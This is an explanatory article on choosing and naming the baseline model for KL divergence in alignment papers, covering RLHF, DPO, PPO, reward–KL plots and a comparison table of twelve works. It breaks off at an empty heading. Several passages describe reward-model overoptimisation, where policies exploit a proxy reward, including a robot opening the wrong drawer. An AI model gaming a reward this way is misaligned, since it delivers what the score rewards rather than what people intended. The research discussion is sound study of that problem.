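# Which model should KL divergence be measured from when alignment results are reported?

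## What a KL number says, and why it needs a named baseline

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, researchers use it to gauge how far training has moved a language model from an earlier version of itself. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as this distribution. KL compares two policies, so a KL figure for a trained model means little unless the author names the policy it was compared with.

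Alignment papers often plot reward, a numerical score for response quality, against KL, and treat the method with higher reward at the same KL as better. But a model trained in several rounds has several earlier versions, and its KL from each is usually different.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The result is the pretrained model, which many papers call the "base model". Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on examples of the responses its developers want, to produce the SFT model. Further stages use judgments of the model's own responses.

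*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the training sequence that later work followed. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations of good responses, then fine-tuned the pretrained model GPT-3 on them, using about 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which is higher for responses that people would probably prefer. The last stage was reinforcement learning. The SFT model generated responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifted the model towards responses with higher scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement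 learning from human feedback (RLHF). The starting policy is the checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from which a given run of preference or reinforcement learning begins. In this case it was the SFT model.

Many current systems keep this loop but get the score from a different source. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as running unit tests on generated code or comparing a mathematical answer with the known one.

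A learned reward model only estimates what people want. The proxy reward is the score that training optimises, and the gold reward is the score that stands for what people really want. Nobody can compute the gold reward outside the laboratory, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, built an artificial version. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller proxies, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They could then optimise a policy against a proxy and compute the gold reward at every point. The gap between the two scores can grow as training goes on, which is one reason to measure how far a policy has moved.

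Direct preference methods drop the separate reward model and, in their basic form, reinforcement learning too. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It trains the policy on a fixed set of response pairs, each labelled with the preferred response. It relies on a formula given below, and it too needs an earlier model to compare with.

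### The definition, and an example by hand

Write π for the policy under study, ref for the model it is compared with, x for a prompt and y for a response. For one prompt,

KL(π‖ref) = the average of log π(y|x) − log ref(y|x), over responses y drawn from π.

Papers then average over a set of prompts. The term inside the average is the log-ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the reference model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If every response the policy gave were e (about 2.7) times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, the KL would be 1 nat. If every response were about 22,000 times as probable, the KL would be 10 nats.

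Suppose a prompt allows only two answers, A and B. The reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and after training the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The log-ratio for A is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588, and for B it is ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.609. The policy produces A nine times in ten, so

KL(π‖ref) = 0.9 × 0.588 + 0.1 × (−1.609) = 0.368 nats.

A single response can have a negative log-ratio, as B does here, but the average is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Real models have too many possible responses to compute the sum exactly, so practitioners estimate KL from samples, as *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes.

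KL lacks two properties of a distance, although people often call it "KL distance". One of them is symmetry. Averaging over responses drawn from the reference gives 0.511 nats for the same two models instead of 0.368. RLHF work usually uses the order KL(π‖ref), with the trained policy first. Lambert explains in *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that this number becomes large when the new policy puts a lot of probability on responses that were unlikely under the reference.

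KL also breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Suppose the 50/50 model in the example is an SFT model, and the pretrained model before it gave A 0.1 and B 0.9. The SFT model is then 0.511 nats from the pretrained model, and the final policy is 0.368 nats from the SFT model, for a total of 0.879. Measured directly, the final policy is 1.758 nats from the pretrained model, twice that sum. So a reader who knows the KL from one checkpoint cannot work out the KL from another by adding up the steps between them.

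### Reward minus β times KL

KL entered RLHF as part of the training objective. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 models to continue stories in a given style and to summarise texts, and subtracted a penalty from the reward to keep the policy near the model it started from. In the notation that has since become common, training looks for the policy π that maximises

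average reward r(x, y) − β · KL(π‖ref).

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the baseline. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for this penalty. It keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, and it encourages variety. In the style tasks it also helped define the task, since the human judges rated only style and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic.

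The objective has an exact solution:

π\*(y|x) = ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The formula for π\* multiplies the reference's probability for each response by exp(reward/β), then divides by the total Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. To see why π\* is the best policy, we can take logarithms of the formula, solve for r, and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when its KL is zero, which happens only when π equals π\*.

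In the two-answer example, let A earn a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, and set β to 0.455, so that exp(1/β) is 9. The reference's 0.5 for A becomes 4.5 and its 0.5 for B is unchanged. Dividing both by their sum, 5, gives 0.9 and 0.1, the trained policy from before. Its value under the objective is 0.9 − 0.455 × 0.368, or about 0.73. Staying at the reference would give 0.5, and always answering A would give 0.68, because moving from 0.9 to 1 raises the KL penalty by more than it raises the reward. If the reference is instead the pretrained model that gave A only 0.1, the same reward and β lead to 50/50, so the result of training depends partly on which model the penalty is measured from.

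DPO rearranges the formula to solve for the reward: r(x, y) = β · log(π\*(y|x)/ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues combined this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption that the probability of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. Training on the resulting loss, which still contains β and ref, raises the log-ratio of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. A DPO run computes no KL penalty, but its reference shapes the result just as it does in RLHF.

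### One word for three models

Papers use "reference" or "reference policy" for models used for different purposes. The training reference, ref in the objective above, is the model that the KL penalty pulls the trained model towards. Besta and colleagues describe it as a frozen model, usually the checkpoint right after SFT. Lambert says it can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning.

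PPO uses another model as its reference, the policy just before the current update. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed the algorithm for simulated robots and Atari games, where no pretrained model was involved. In each iteration, the current policy collects experience, several passes of optimisation improve it on that experience, and the improved version becomes the new starting point. A large change based on a small batch of data can wreck the policy, so PPO limits each update. Its main version removes any incentive to push the ratio between the new and old probabilities of an action outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. An alternative version subtracts a penalty from the objective, equal to β times the KL divergence measured from the recent policy. This β is unrelated to the one in the RLHF penalty, but the two are easy to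 confuse. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026), for instance, gives a PPO-style objective as expected advantage (how much better an action does than the policy's average) minus β times KL, with the recent policy where an RLHF paper would put the SFT model.

A model can stay close to its recent policy at each update and still drift far from its initial policy, because small steps add up. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the KL from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

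The reporting baseline is the model that a published KL number is measured from. It plays no part in training. To get the number, a researcher samples responses from the trained policy, computes their log-probabilities under the policy and under the baseline, and averages the difference. Any saved checkpoint can serve as the baseline if it splits text into the same tokens as the policy.

A run with no KL penalty (β = 0) can still report KL. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their reinforcement learning experiments except those that studied the penalty itself, but they still plotted KL from the initial policy, the SFT model, on the horizontal axis. These runs had no active training reference, though PPO held each update near a recent policy. Lambert's lecture on post-training, *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, shows the public log of a run that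 took the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The log tracks KL over about a million episodes, even though β was zero.

Even a nonzero KL penalty may have very little effect. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used a coefficient of 0.001, and KL typically stayed below 100, so the penalty typically reduced reward by less than 0.1. A reward difference of 0.1 between two responses moves the predicted preference from 50% to about 52.5%. The paper says the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary", but it still plots reward against the square root of KL.

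Dropping the penalty has since become common in some areas. In his lecture, Lambert lists GLM-5 among the models whose developers removed it, and says that the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. In training on long tool-using tasks, the pressing problem is often drift between the policy being updated and the slightly older copy that generated the data, while drift from the start of training matters less for stability. Researchers can still report KL from the start of training, but the training code no longer provides an obvious model to measure it from, so they have to choose one.

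### How to read a reward–KL plot

Each point on a reward–KL plot is one policy, with its KL from the reporting baseline on the horizontal axis and its average reward on the vertical axis. The policy can be a checkpoint saved during training, the final model from a run, or best-of-n at a given n, which draws n responses from a policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. A method's reward–KL frontier is the highest reward it reaches at each level of KL. A vertical line through the plot shows which method has more reward at the same KL, and a horizontal line shows which needs less KL for the same reward.

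Rafailov and colleagues built such a frontier to compare DPO with PPO and other methods. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews and used this SFT model as the reference. The models had to continue reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They made 22 training runs with different settings, including target KLs of 3, 6, 9 and 12 for PPO and β values between 0.05 and 5 for DPO. Every 100 steps, they measured reward and KL on test prompts. They plotted both because a slightly higher reward with much higher KL "is not necessarily desirable". The DPO points lay above the PPO points throughout, even when PPO could train on the true reward.

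Ziegler and colleagues drew an early plot of this kind, which also shows the highest reward any method could reach at each KL. To estimate that curve, they sampled many continuations from the reference, reweighted them by exp(reward/β) as in the exact solution, and estimated the resulting reward and KL for a range of β. Policies trained on 2 million continuations fell well short of the curve, and longer training closed most of the gap. A different reference would give a different curve, because the curve is computed by reweighting the reference's own continuations.

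Researchers often plot KL on a square-root scale because reward tends to rise almost linearly with √KL early in training. Anthropic's researchers explained this by arguing that, for a small change to the policy, reward grows in proportion to the change and KL in proportion to its square, so reward grows in proportion to √KL. The argument measures KL from the policy at the start of the run and assumes that nobody has already optimised that policy for the reward. The reward axis can also depend on the baseline. Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model so that the initial policy scored zero on average, which places that policy at the origin. They also plotted proxy and gold reward as separate curves, so a reader has to check which one a claim of "more reward" refers to.

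### KL as a budget

Papers gradually began to describe KL as a budget. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore set a target KL, 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment, and used a controller that raised β when KL was above the target and lowered it when KL was below. Gao and colleagues later described KL as "a resource to be spent", and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) labels one of its plots "KL budget versus win-rates".

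Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, formalise the KL budget by maximising proxy reward while keeping KL from a base policy at or below a limit K. For the exact solution, every penalty weight on KL corresponds to some limit K. In a simplified model where the gold rewards of responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, they prove that the gain over the base policy cannot exceed σ√(2K), so quadrupling K doubles this bound. The proof assumes that the base policy picks its responses without any information about their rewards. An SFT model that has learned from good examples hardly meets this assumption, so the bound does not carry over unchanged to every checkpoint a paper might measure KL from.

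Papers are imprecise about which model they measure KL from. Gao and colleagues measured from a model that had already gone through SFT, but Aouad and colleagues call it the "pre-trained policy" when summarising that work. Their own base policy is Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. Ziegler and colleagues wrote of staying close to the pretrained model, though for the style tasks they had first fine-tuned that model on books and lowered its sampling temperature, which makes its likelier words likelier still. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, defines the reference as the original model before training, but doesn't specify which stage of training. Where developers repeat reward modelling and reinforcement learning in rounds, *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) describes setting the reference to the starting model of each round, so that KL from the reference returns to zero at the start of each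 round while the model keeps moving away from where it first began. When a plot compares two methods at "equal KL", readers therefore need to know which checkpoint KL was measured from.

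## What alignment papers report

When researchers first plotted reward against KL for language models, they had one obvious checkpoint to measure from, because the starting policy and the training reference were the same model. Researchers now make the same plot for models with several earlier checkpoints, and some training methods use no reference model.

### From a diagnostic to a ranking

Ziegler and colleagues described their baseline in enough detail for a reader to rebuild it. For their reward–KL plot, the baseline was a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, fine-tuned on BookCorpus and sampled at temperature 0.7. The prompts were book excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens, and every continuation had 24 tokens. The reward was a classifier's log odds that the text was a positive review. Because the continuations had a fixed length, readers can convert total KL to an average per token. One set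 of runs aimed for a KL of 8 nats, which is a third of a nat per token.

The controller that steered those runs towards a target KL changed β by at most 2% at each update. Lambert writes that the open-source training library TRL once included this controller but dropped it in a later rewrite, and that practitioners now tend to use a small fixed β or no penalty.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned models to summarise Reddit posts, then trained policies against a reward model with a range of β values. The SFT model was both the starting policy and the reference for the KL penalty. They plotted human judgments on the vertical axis, based on labellers' comparisons of the policies' summaries with ones the original posters had written. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, until the reward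 model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

The paper labels one heavily optimised policy "KL 250". If KL is measured in nats and the summaries stayed within the task's 48-token limit, that is more than 5 nats per token. Each token would then be, on geometric average, about 180 times as probable under the policy as under the SFT model. The plot was meant to show how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before the model's scores stop being useful, not to rank training methods.

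Anthropic's researchers also used KL to study their own runs in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which plots reward against √KL. They estimated KL from samples the policy produced during training, so the estimates are for training prompts and a policy that was still changing. They found the nearly straight line striking and guessed that it might be an upper bound on the reward a policy can reach at a given KL. Aouad and colleagues later proved a bound with the same square-root form.

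The 2023 DPO paper turned the plot of reward against KL into a comparison of algorithms. "Equal KL" had a clear meaning in that experiment because every policy was measured against the same SFT model on the same test prompts.

### Twelve works side by side

The table below covers twelve works, seven of them from 2025 or 2026. Each work penalises KL, explicitly removes the penalty or reports a KL result, and together they cover several kinds of training. They are a convenience sample, so counts from the table do not show how common a practice is in the field.

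Six of the papers train language models against learned rewards. The oldest, by Ziegler and colleagues, serves as a point of comparison. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) tests preference labels from an AI model in place of human ones. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) introduces ABC, which spreads the reward for a response over its tokens. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) passes rewards through a log-sigmoid function, which flattens out at high values, before training on them. *Equilibrate RLHF* tries to balance helpfulness and safety. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), by Brown, Wells and colleagues, compares PPO with their own algorithm, KLQ.

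The table's entry on preference training without reinforcement learning is *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which compares DPO with related losses. Three entries use tasks whose answers a program can check. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) trains models to add long numbers, *DAPO* (2025) is a recipe for models that reason at length before answering, and the third entry is the OLMo 2 run whose public log Lambert shows in his lecture. The last two entries come from outside language modelling. *Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes image generators, and *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains robot policies.

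Each row records the information given where the paper defines its penalty or presents its KL result. A dash means the information is missing there, though it may appear elsewhere in the paper. "Role only" means the paper describes the baseline by its place in training, such as "the SFT model", without identifying a particular checkpoint. If a paper gives no reporting baseline, the last column refers to the training reference.

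| Work | Reporting baseline | Training reference | Same model? | Unit | Prompts | Named precisely enough to reproduce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Starting policy | Starting policy | Yes | Sequence of 24 tokens | Book excerpts, 32–64 tokens | Yes |
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, 2023 | — | SFT model | — | Sequence | — | Role only |
| *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2024 | "Reference policy" | "Reference policy" | Yes | — | — | Not in that passage |
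| *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, 2024 | — | — | — | — | — | Not in that passage |
| Tang and colleagues, 2024 | SFT model | SFT model | Yes | Sequence | Summarisation data | Role only |
| *Equilibrate RLHF*, 2025 | — | Starting model of each round | — | Sequence | — | Role only |
| *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, 2025 | — | Pretrained model | — | Token | Addition problems | Role only |
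| *DAPO*, 2025 | — | None | — | — | — | No baseline |
| Brown and colleagues, 2025 | SFT model | SFT model | Yes | Sequence, as a sum over tokens | Held-out posts and dialogues | Yes |
| OLMo 2 run, shown by Lambert, 2026 | "Reference" | None active (β = 0) | — | — | Training prompts | Starting model only |
| Ping and colleagues, 2026 | Pretrained model | Pretrained model | Yes | Denoising step | — | Yes |
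| Luo and colleagues, 2026 | Initial policy of each study | Initial policy, in the theoretical analysis | Yes | — | — | Role and training history |

Every paper that gives both the baseline for its reported KL and the reference model used in training uses the same model for both. The baseline usually seems to be carried over from the training setup rather than chosen separately. This is harmless as long as the methods being compared share a reference.

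*DAPO* removes the KL term from training, which leaves no reference model to adopt as the baseline for reporting KL. It argues that RLHF aims to change behaviour without moving far from the initial model, whereas a model learning to reason at length may have to move a long way. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so there is no learned reward model to exploit. The argument for removing the penalty gives no reason to stop measuring KL. It rests on a claim about how far such models move, but the passage gives no figure for that distance.

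Only the rows for Ziegler and colleagues and for Brown and colleagues have no gaps. Brown and colleagues used one SFT version of Pythia-1B, a small open language model, for summarising Reddit posts and another for dialogue, and started both algorithms from the same version in each task. They varied the penalty coefficient and measured reward and KL at the end of each run, on prompts held out from training. They also explain that the KL of a whole response equals the expected sum of the KLs at its tokens if the objective gives later tokens full weight.

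The two algorithms reached about the same reward–KL frontier, though the results were noisy enough that reward did not rise steadily with KL. GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, preferred KLQ's responses at every coefficient tested. The comparison used only 32 prompts per dataset, so the confidence intervals were wide, and it matched the algorithms by coefficient, which does not guarantee equal KL. KLQ's advantage could therefore come partly from a difference in KL and partly from qualities that the reward model missed.

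The image-generation study, *Flow-DPPO*, measures KL in a very different unit. Its generators turn random noise into a picture over a series of denoising steps, and each step that includes randomness draws from a normal distribution. When two models use the same standard deviation σ at a step, their KL at that step is exactly the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². Ping and colleagues use this formula to limit each update's KL from the previous policy and to report the final model's KL from the pretrained model.

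On the image model FLUX2-klein-base-9B, trained to improve one benchmark score, Flow-DPPO reached 85.1 at a KL of 0.00017 per step, while an older method, Flow-GRPO, reached 84.5 at 0.00077. Flow-DPPO had both the higher score and the lower KL, so the end points are enough to settle that comparison. With another way of adding noise, Flow-DPPO scored 92.6 at 0.00068 and Flow-GRPO scored 82.7 at 0.00024. Flow-DPPO again had the higher score but also the higher KL, so the end points alone cannot show which method would have scored higher at the same KL.

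These figures refer to single denoising steps, so they are on a different scale from the 8 nats in the Ziegler runs. Even figures from two image papers with the same baseline may not be comparable. For example, Ping and colleagues mention earlier work that left out the division by 2σ² to keep the computation stable.

Luo and colleagues trained a robot to open a drawer, with rewards from Robometer, a model that judges success from camera images. Successes rose by 10.2 percentage points, but cases where the robot opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of success raised wrong-drawer cases by only 1.6 points. The Robometer policies ended about as far from the initial policy, in KL, as policies trained on rewards that did not have this effect, which rules out greater distance from the initial policy as the explanation.

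The robot study has two initial policies, one from supervised training alone and one that had already gone through reinforcement learning against a different reward model. KL measured from the second leaves out the change from that earlier reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each trained policy with a control from the same initial policy. Pooling KL figures from both groups would mix two baselines.

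### Names that fit more than one checkpoint

*Dense Reward for Free* reports that ABC got more reward than ordinary RLHF at almost every distance from "the reference policy", but the passage doesn't specify which checkpoint that was. The paper's comparison can still be sound if the distances for both methods were measured from the same checkpoint. Anyone adding a third method to the plot would need to know which one it was.

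Notation can cause the same trouble. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* writes the pretrained model as π with the subscript "old", which in PPO papers normally means the policy just before the current update. Tang and colleagues refer to a single model in three ways: π with the subscript "ref", π with the subscript "sft", and "initialization". Readers can work this out from the setup, but a search for papers that measure KL from "the SFT model" might miss this one.

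Terms such as "pretrained" and "SFT" no longer have fixed meanings either. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) train a model to notice and correct its own false claims. The method section describes the starting policy as a pretrained model, Gemma-3-12B, but the abstract names Gemma-3-12B-IT, the instruction-tuned version. Google releases both, so "KL from the base model" could mean KL from either one.

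Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LIRE*, describe starting from "the pretrained LLM", but the model in their experiments is Alpaca-7B, which had already been instruction-tuned. In their results, "SFT" means Alpaca after a further round of tuning, which they state to explain why the "SFT" scores are fairly competitive. KL divergence measured from their "pretrained" model would therefore be measured from what other papers would call the SFT model.

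In most of these cases, a paper can identify the reference model by giving its full release name and the data used for any later tuning. Ziegler and colleagues also needed to state the temperature, because lowering it changes the model's probabilities and therefore the KL.

### A coefficient in place of a measurement

The penalty coefficient, β, is easier to report than a KL because the researcher chooses it before training, but β alone does not determine how far a policy moves. In the earlier two-answer example, a reward of 1 for answer A and a β of 0.455 gave a KL of 0.368 nats. If the reward for A doubles and β stays the same, the best policy gives A a probability of 0.988, and its KL rises to 0.627 nats. Any change in the scale of the reward model's scores changes the KL in this way, even if the ranking of responses stays the same.

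*Transforming and Combining Rewards* develops a rule of thumb for predicting the final KL from the KL coefficient, so that policies can be compared at the same KL after training has converged. Policies trained on the transformed reward needed a smaller coefficient to reach the same KL as those trained on the raw reward, because the transformation flattens high rewards and the policy gains less reward by moving further. The coefficients also varied with the reward, from 0.169 to 0.32 for harmlessness alone and from 0.078 to 0.168 for an equal mix of helpfulness and harmlessness. Comparing methods at a single coefficient would therefore have meant comparing policies at different KLs.

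The formula that uses β can also differ between papers. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* multiplies the reward by 1 − β and subtracts β times KL, so its β lies between 0 and 1. Dividing by 1 − β gives the usual form, with a KL coefficient of β/(1 − β). A β of 0.5 in that paper corresponds to 1 in the usual notation. The two values are nearly equal when β is small. For example, 0.05 becomes about 0.053.

Some preference methods change β during training. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) adjusts it separately for each pair of responses, so one value cannot describe the whole run. Tang and colleagues found that even when β is fixed, losses with similar trade-offs between KL and performance did best at different values of β.

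Settings in training software are also a poor guide because they can differ from those used in a reported run. Lambert says that open-instruct, the code base behind the OLMo 2 run, now uses a fixed β of 0.05. The run itself used a β of zero. A reader who assumed the current setting would get the coefficient wrong and still have no measured KL.

### KL as a training log

Practitioners watch KL while a model trains. Lambert explains that a very large value usually indicates a bug or a broken model. In the OLMo 2 log, KL rises and then fluctuates while reward climbs, which he describes as healthy. The exact baseline matters less for this purpose, since an engineer needs to see changes within one run.

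A KL curve must be measured more carefully when it is used to compare methods. A training log averages KL over whichever prompts were in the current batch, while the policy keeps changing. Brown and colleagues evaluate fixed checkpoints on held-out prompts, so both algorithms are tested in the same way. Anthropic's √KL plot is more like a training log, because its estimates came from training samples.

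"Reward at equal KL" can also be ambiguous within a single run. In *Dense Reward for Free*, the KL of ordinary RLHF rose too far and then fell as training converged, so the run passed through some KL values twice, possibly with different rewards. A frontier keeps the higher reward at each KL, while a comparison of final checkpoints uses only the end of the run. The paper also warns that stopping at a target KL could end such a run too early.

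One of the older image methods in the Ping study collapsed at epoch 480. The study reports its KL at the last logged step, with a note saying so. Without that note, readers would have taken the figure for the result of a completed run.

### What multi-stage models disclose

A model that goes through SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning has at least three earlier checkpoints from which its final KL could be measured. A full account would also give each stage KL, the KL of the policy at the end of a stage from the policy at its start. The penalty coefficient from the last stage doesn't give any of these numbers.

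Lambert's lecture describes how several recent open-weight recipes regularise training. It gives no KL value for GLM-5, Kimi or TMax, his own group's recipe for models that work in a computer terminal. His account of GLM-5 and Kimi is second-hand, so the original reports may contain figures he left out.

The GLM-5 team dropped its KL penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". For TMax, Lambert's group found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe set the penalty coefficient β to zero. The instabilities grew worse in tasks with more than ten model turns and did not occur in tasks with fewer than five.

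GLM-5 and Kimi limit how far the model being trained drifts from the copy that generated its training data. They block updates from tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two. The copy is replaced during training, so even a full record of this distance would not show how far the model had moved from its SFT or pretrained version. *Equilibrate RLHF* has a milder form of the same problem because its reference model changes each round.

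A developer can fill this gap by saving a checkpoint at the end of each stage and measuring the final model's KL from each one. If the developer releases the checkpoints, outside researchers can make the same measurements.

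## Measuring from the policy where reinforcement learning starts

Papers that compare alignment methods at equal KL usually measure it from the starting policy, which in most cases is an SFT model that is already the training reference. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), for example, uses the seed model as the DPO reference by default.

Measuring KL from the starting checkpoint makes sense because it is zero at the first training step, so any later KL comes from the run under study and not from pretraining or SFT. The inventor of a new preference loss did not design those earlier stages and often did not carry them out. PPO, DPO and most other methods can begin from the same checkpoint, so their curves start at the same point. A researcher can then change one part of the training procedure and see what difference it makes.

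### Where the reward model can be trusted

In standard RLHF, the reward model learns from comparisons of the SFT model's responses. As reinforcement learning changes the policy, its responses become less like those in the comparisons. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse this as distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it has to score. They assume that no reward model reproduces human judgement exactly, so training can only find the best approximation for the responses in its data. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary training finds the best approximation for the SFT model's responses, but this is generally the best approximation for the current policy's responses only at the first update. Collecting more labels on SFT responses does not remove the resulting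 error.

Their remedy, off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM), retrains the reward model on the same labelled pairs but gives each pair a weight:

weight = π(y₁|x)/SFT(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x)/SFT(y₂|x).

Pairs that the current policy would often produce get more weight. The logarithm of a pair's weight is the sum of two log-ratios, so its average over pairs drawn from the current policy is exactly twice the policy's KL from the SFT model. At a KL of 3 nats, the geometric average of the weights is e⁶, or about 400. KL from the SFT model therefore directly measures how much correction the reward model's training data would need.

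Ackermann and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the corrected reward model's error that grows in proportion to the largest weight, W. One term of the bound is proportional to W/√N, where N is the number of labelled pairs. Since W is at least e raised to twice the KL, keeping that term constant as the policy moves from 0 to 1 nat takes at least 55 times as many pairs. The real error may grow more slowly than the bound. In experiments on Reddit summaries and a chatbot task, policies trained with OCRM did better than those trained with standard PPO or DPO.

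The argument only works if the reward model learned from responses close to the starting policy's, but research projects often use ready-made data instead. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) describes UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset whose responses come from a large pool of models, including GPT-4. With a reward model trained on such data, a policy could move away from its SFT model and towards responses that the reward model scores accurately. KL from the starting policy would still isolate the method's effect, but it would be a poor guide to where the reward model can be trusted.

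### Online against offline training

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment of this type. It compares online training, where the policy generates new responses as it learns, with offline training on a fixed set of labelled pairs. Tang, Guo and colleagues used KL from the SFT model as the budget, as Gao and colleagues had done, and deliberately did not equalise the amount of computation.

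The online and offline versions both used identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO. DPO's loss keeps falling as the preferred response's log-ratio rises further above the rejected response's. IPO's loss is the squared difference between this gap and a fixed target, which the paper's appendix gives as 1/(2β), or 5 nats at the paper's usual β of 0.1. (The main text prints the target as β/2, which would contradict the paper's statement that a larger β means stronger regularisation.) Both versions started from the same SFT model, but their response pairs came from different sources.

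The experiment covered four datasets: OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and side-by-side comparisons from Chat Arena. All the models were T5X language models. As in the Gao experiments, a large model relabelled the training pairs in place of human judges. This "golden" preference model had 11 billion parameters and predicted which of two responses people would prefer. The offline policies learned directly from the relabelled pairs. For the online policies, a smaller proxy preference model learned from the same pairs and then labelled the policy's new responses. In the main experiments, the proxy and the policies each had 770 million parameters.

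The researchers ran SFT on both the preferred and the rejected responses from all four datasets. This kept the starting policy close to the data behind the preference models, so the experiment meets the condition for the trust argument by design. They measured performance as the win rate on 2,048 prompts against a fixed policy trained online with the golden model, which also served as the judge. To estimate KL, they sampled one response to each of 256 training prompts and summed the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at every position.

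Each point on the plots is one checkpoint. The online runs all used the same settings, while the offline points came from a sweep over three learning rates, three values of β and two training lengths, so any advantage from tuning went to offline training. In both cases, the win rate first rose with KL and then fell. At the same KL, online training generally had the higher win rate. Its peak win rate was also higher on all four datasets, by more on summarisation and helpfulness than on the other two.

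Measuring KL from a different baseline would shift the points along the KL axis and could change which method leads at a given KL. The peak win rate would stay the same, because finding it does not require KL.

The experiment also supports the trust argument directly. When Tang and colleagues tested the proxy preference model on responses from successive stages of an online run, its agreement with the golden model declined as the policy drifted. They plotted accuracy against training steps, not KL, so the result shows the direction of the effect but not its size per nat.

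To find the cause of the gap, the researchers saved every pair from an online run and trained an offline policy on them in random order. This barely helped, except on Chat Arena, where the offline policy came close to the online one. Better responses did not help much either. When both responses in each pair came from the final online policy, offline training improved only slightly on the SFT model. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked better, so offline training seems to need data that the starting policy could plausibly have produced.

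The gap remained in most cases when IPO was replaced with a simpler loss that trains the policy to imitate the better of two responses, though on Chat Arena the offline version did slightly better at high KL. The gap narrowed slowly as policies grew to 3 and 11 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards and the judge was simulated, and the researchers note that state-of-the-art models might change the conclusion somewhat.

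### What has changed since 2025

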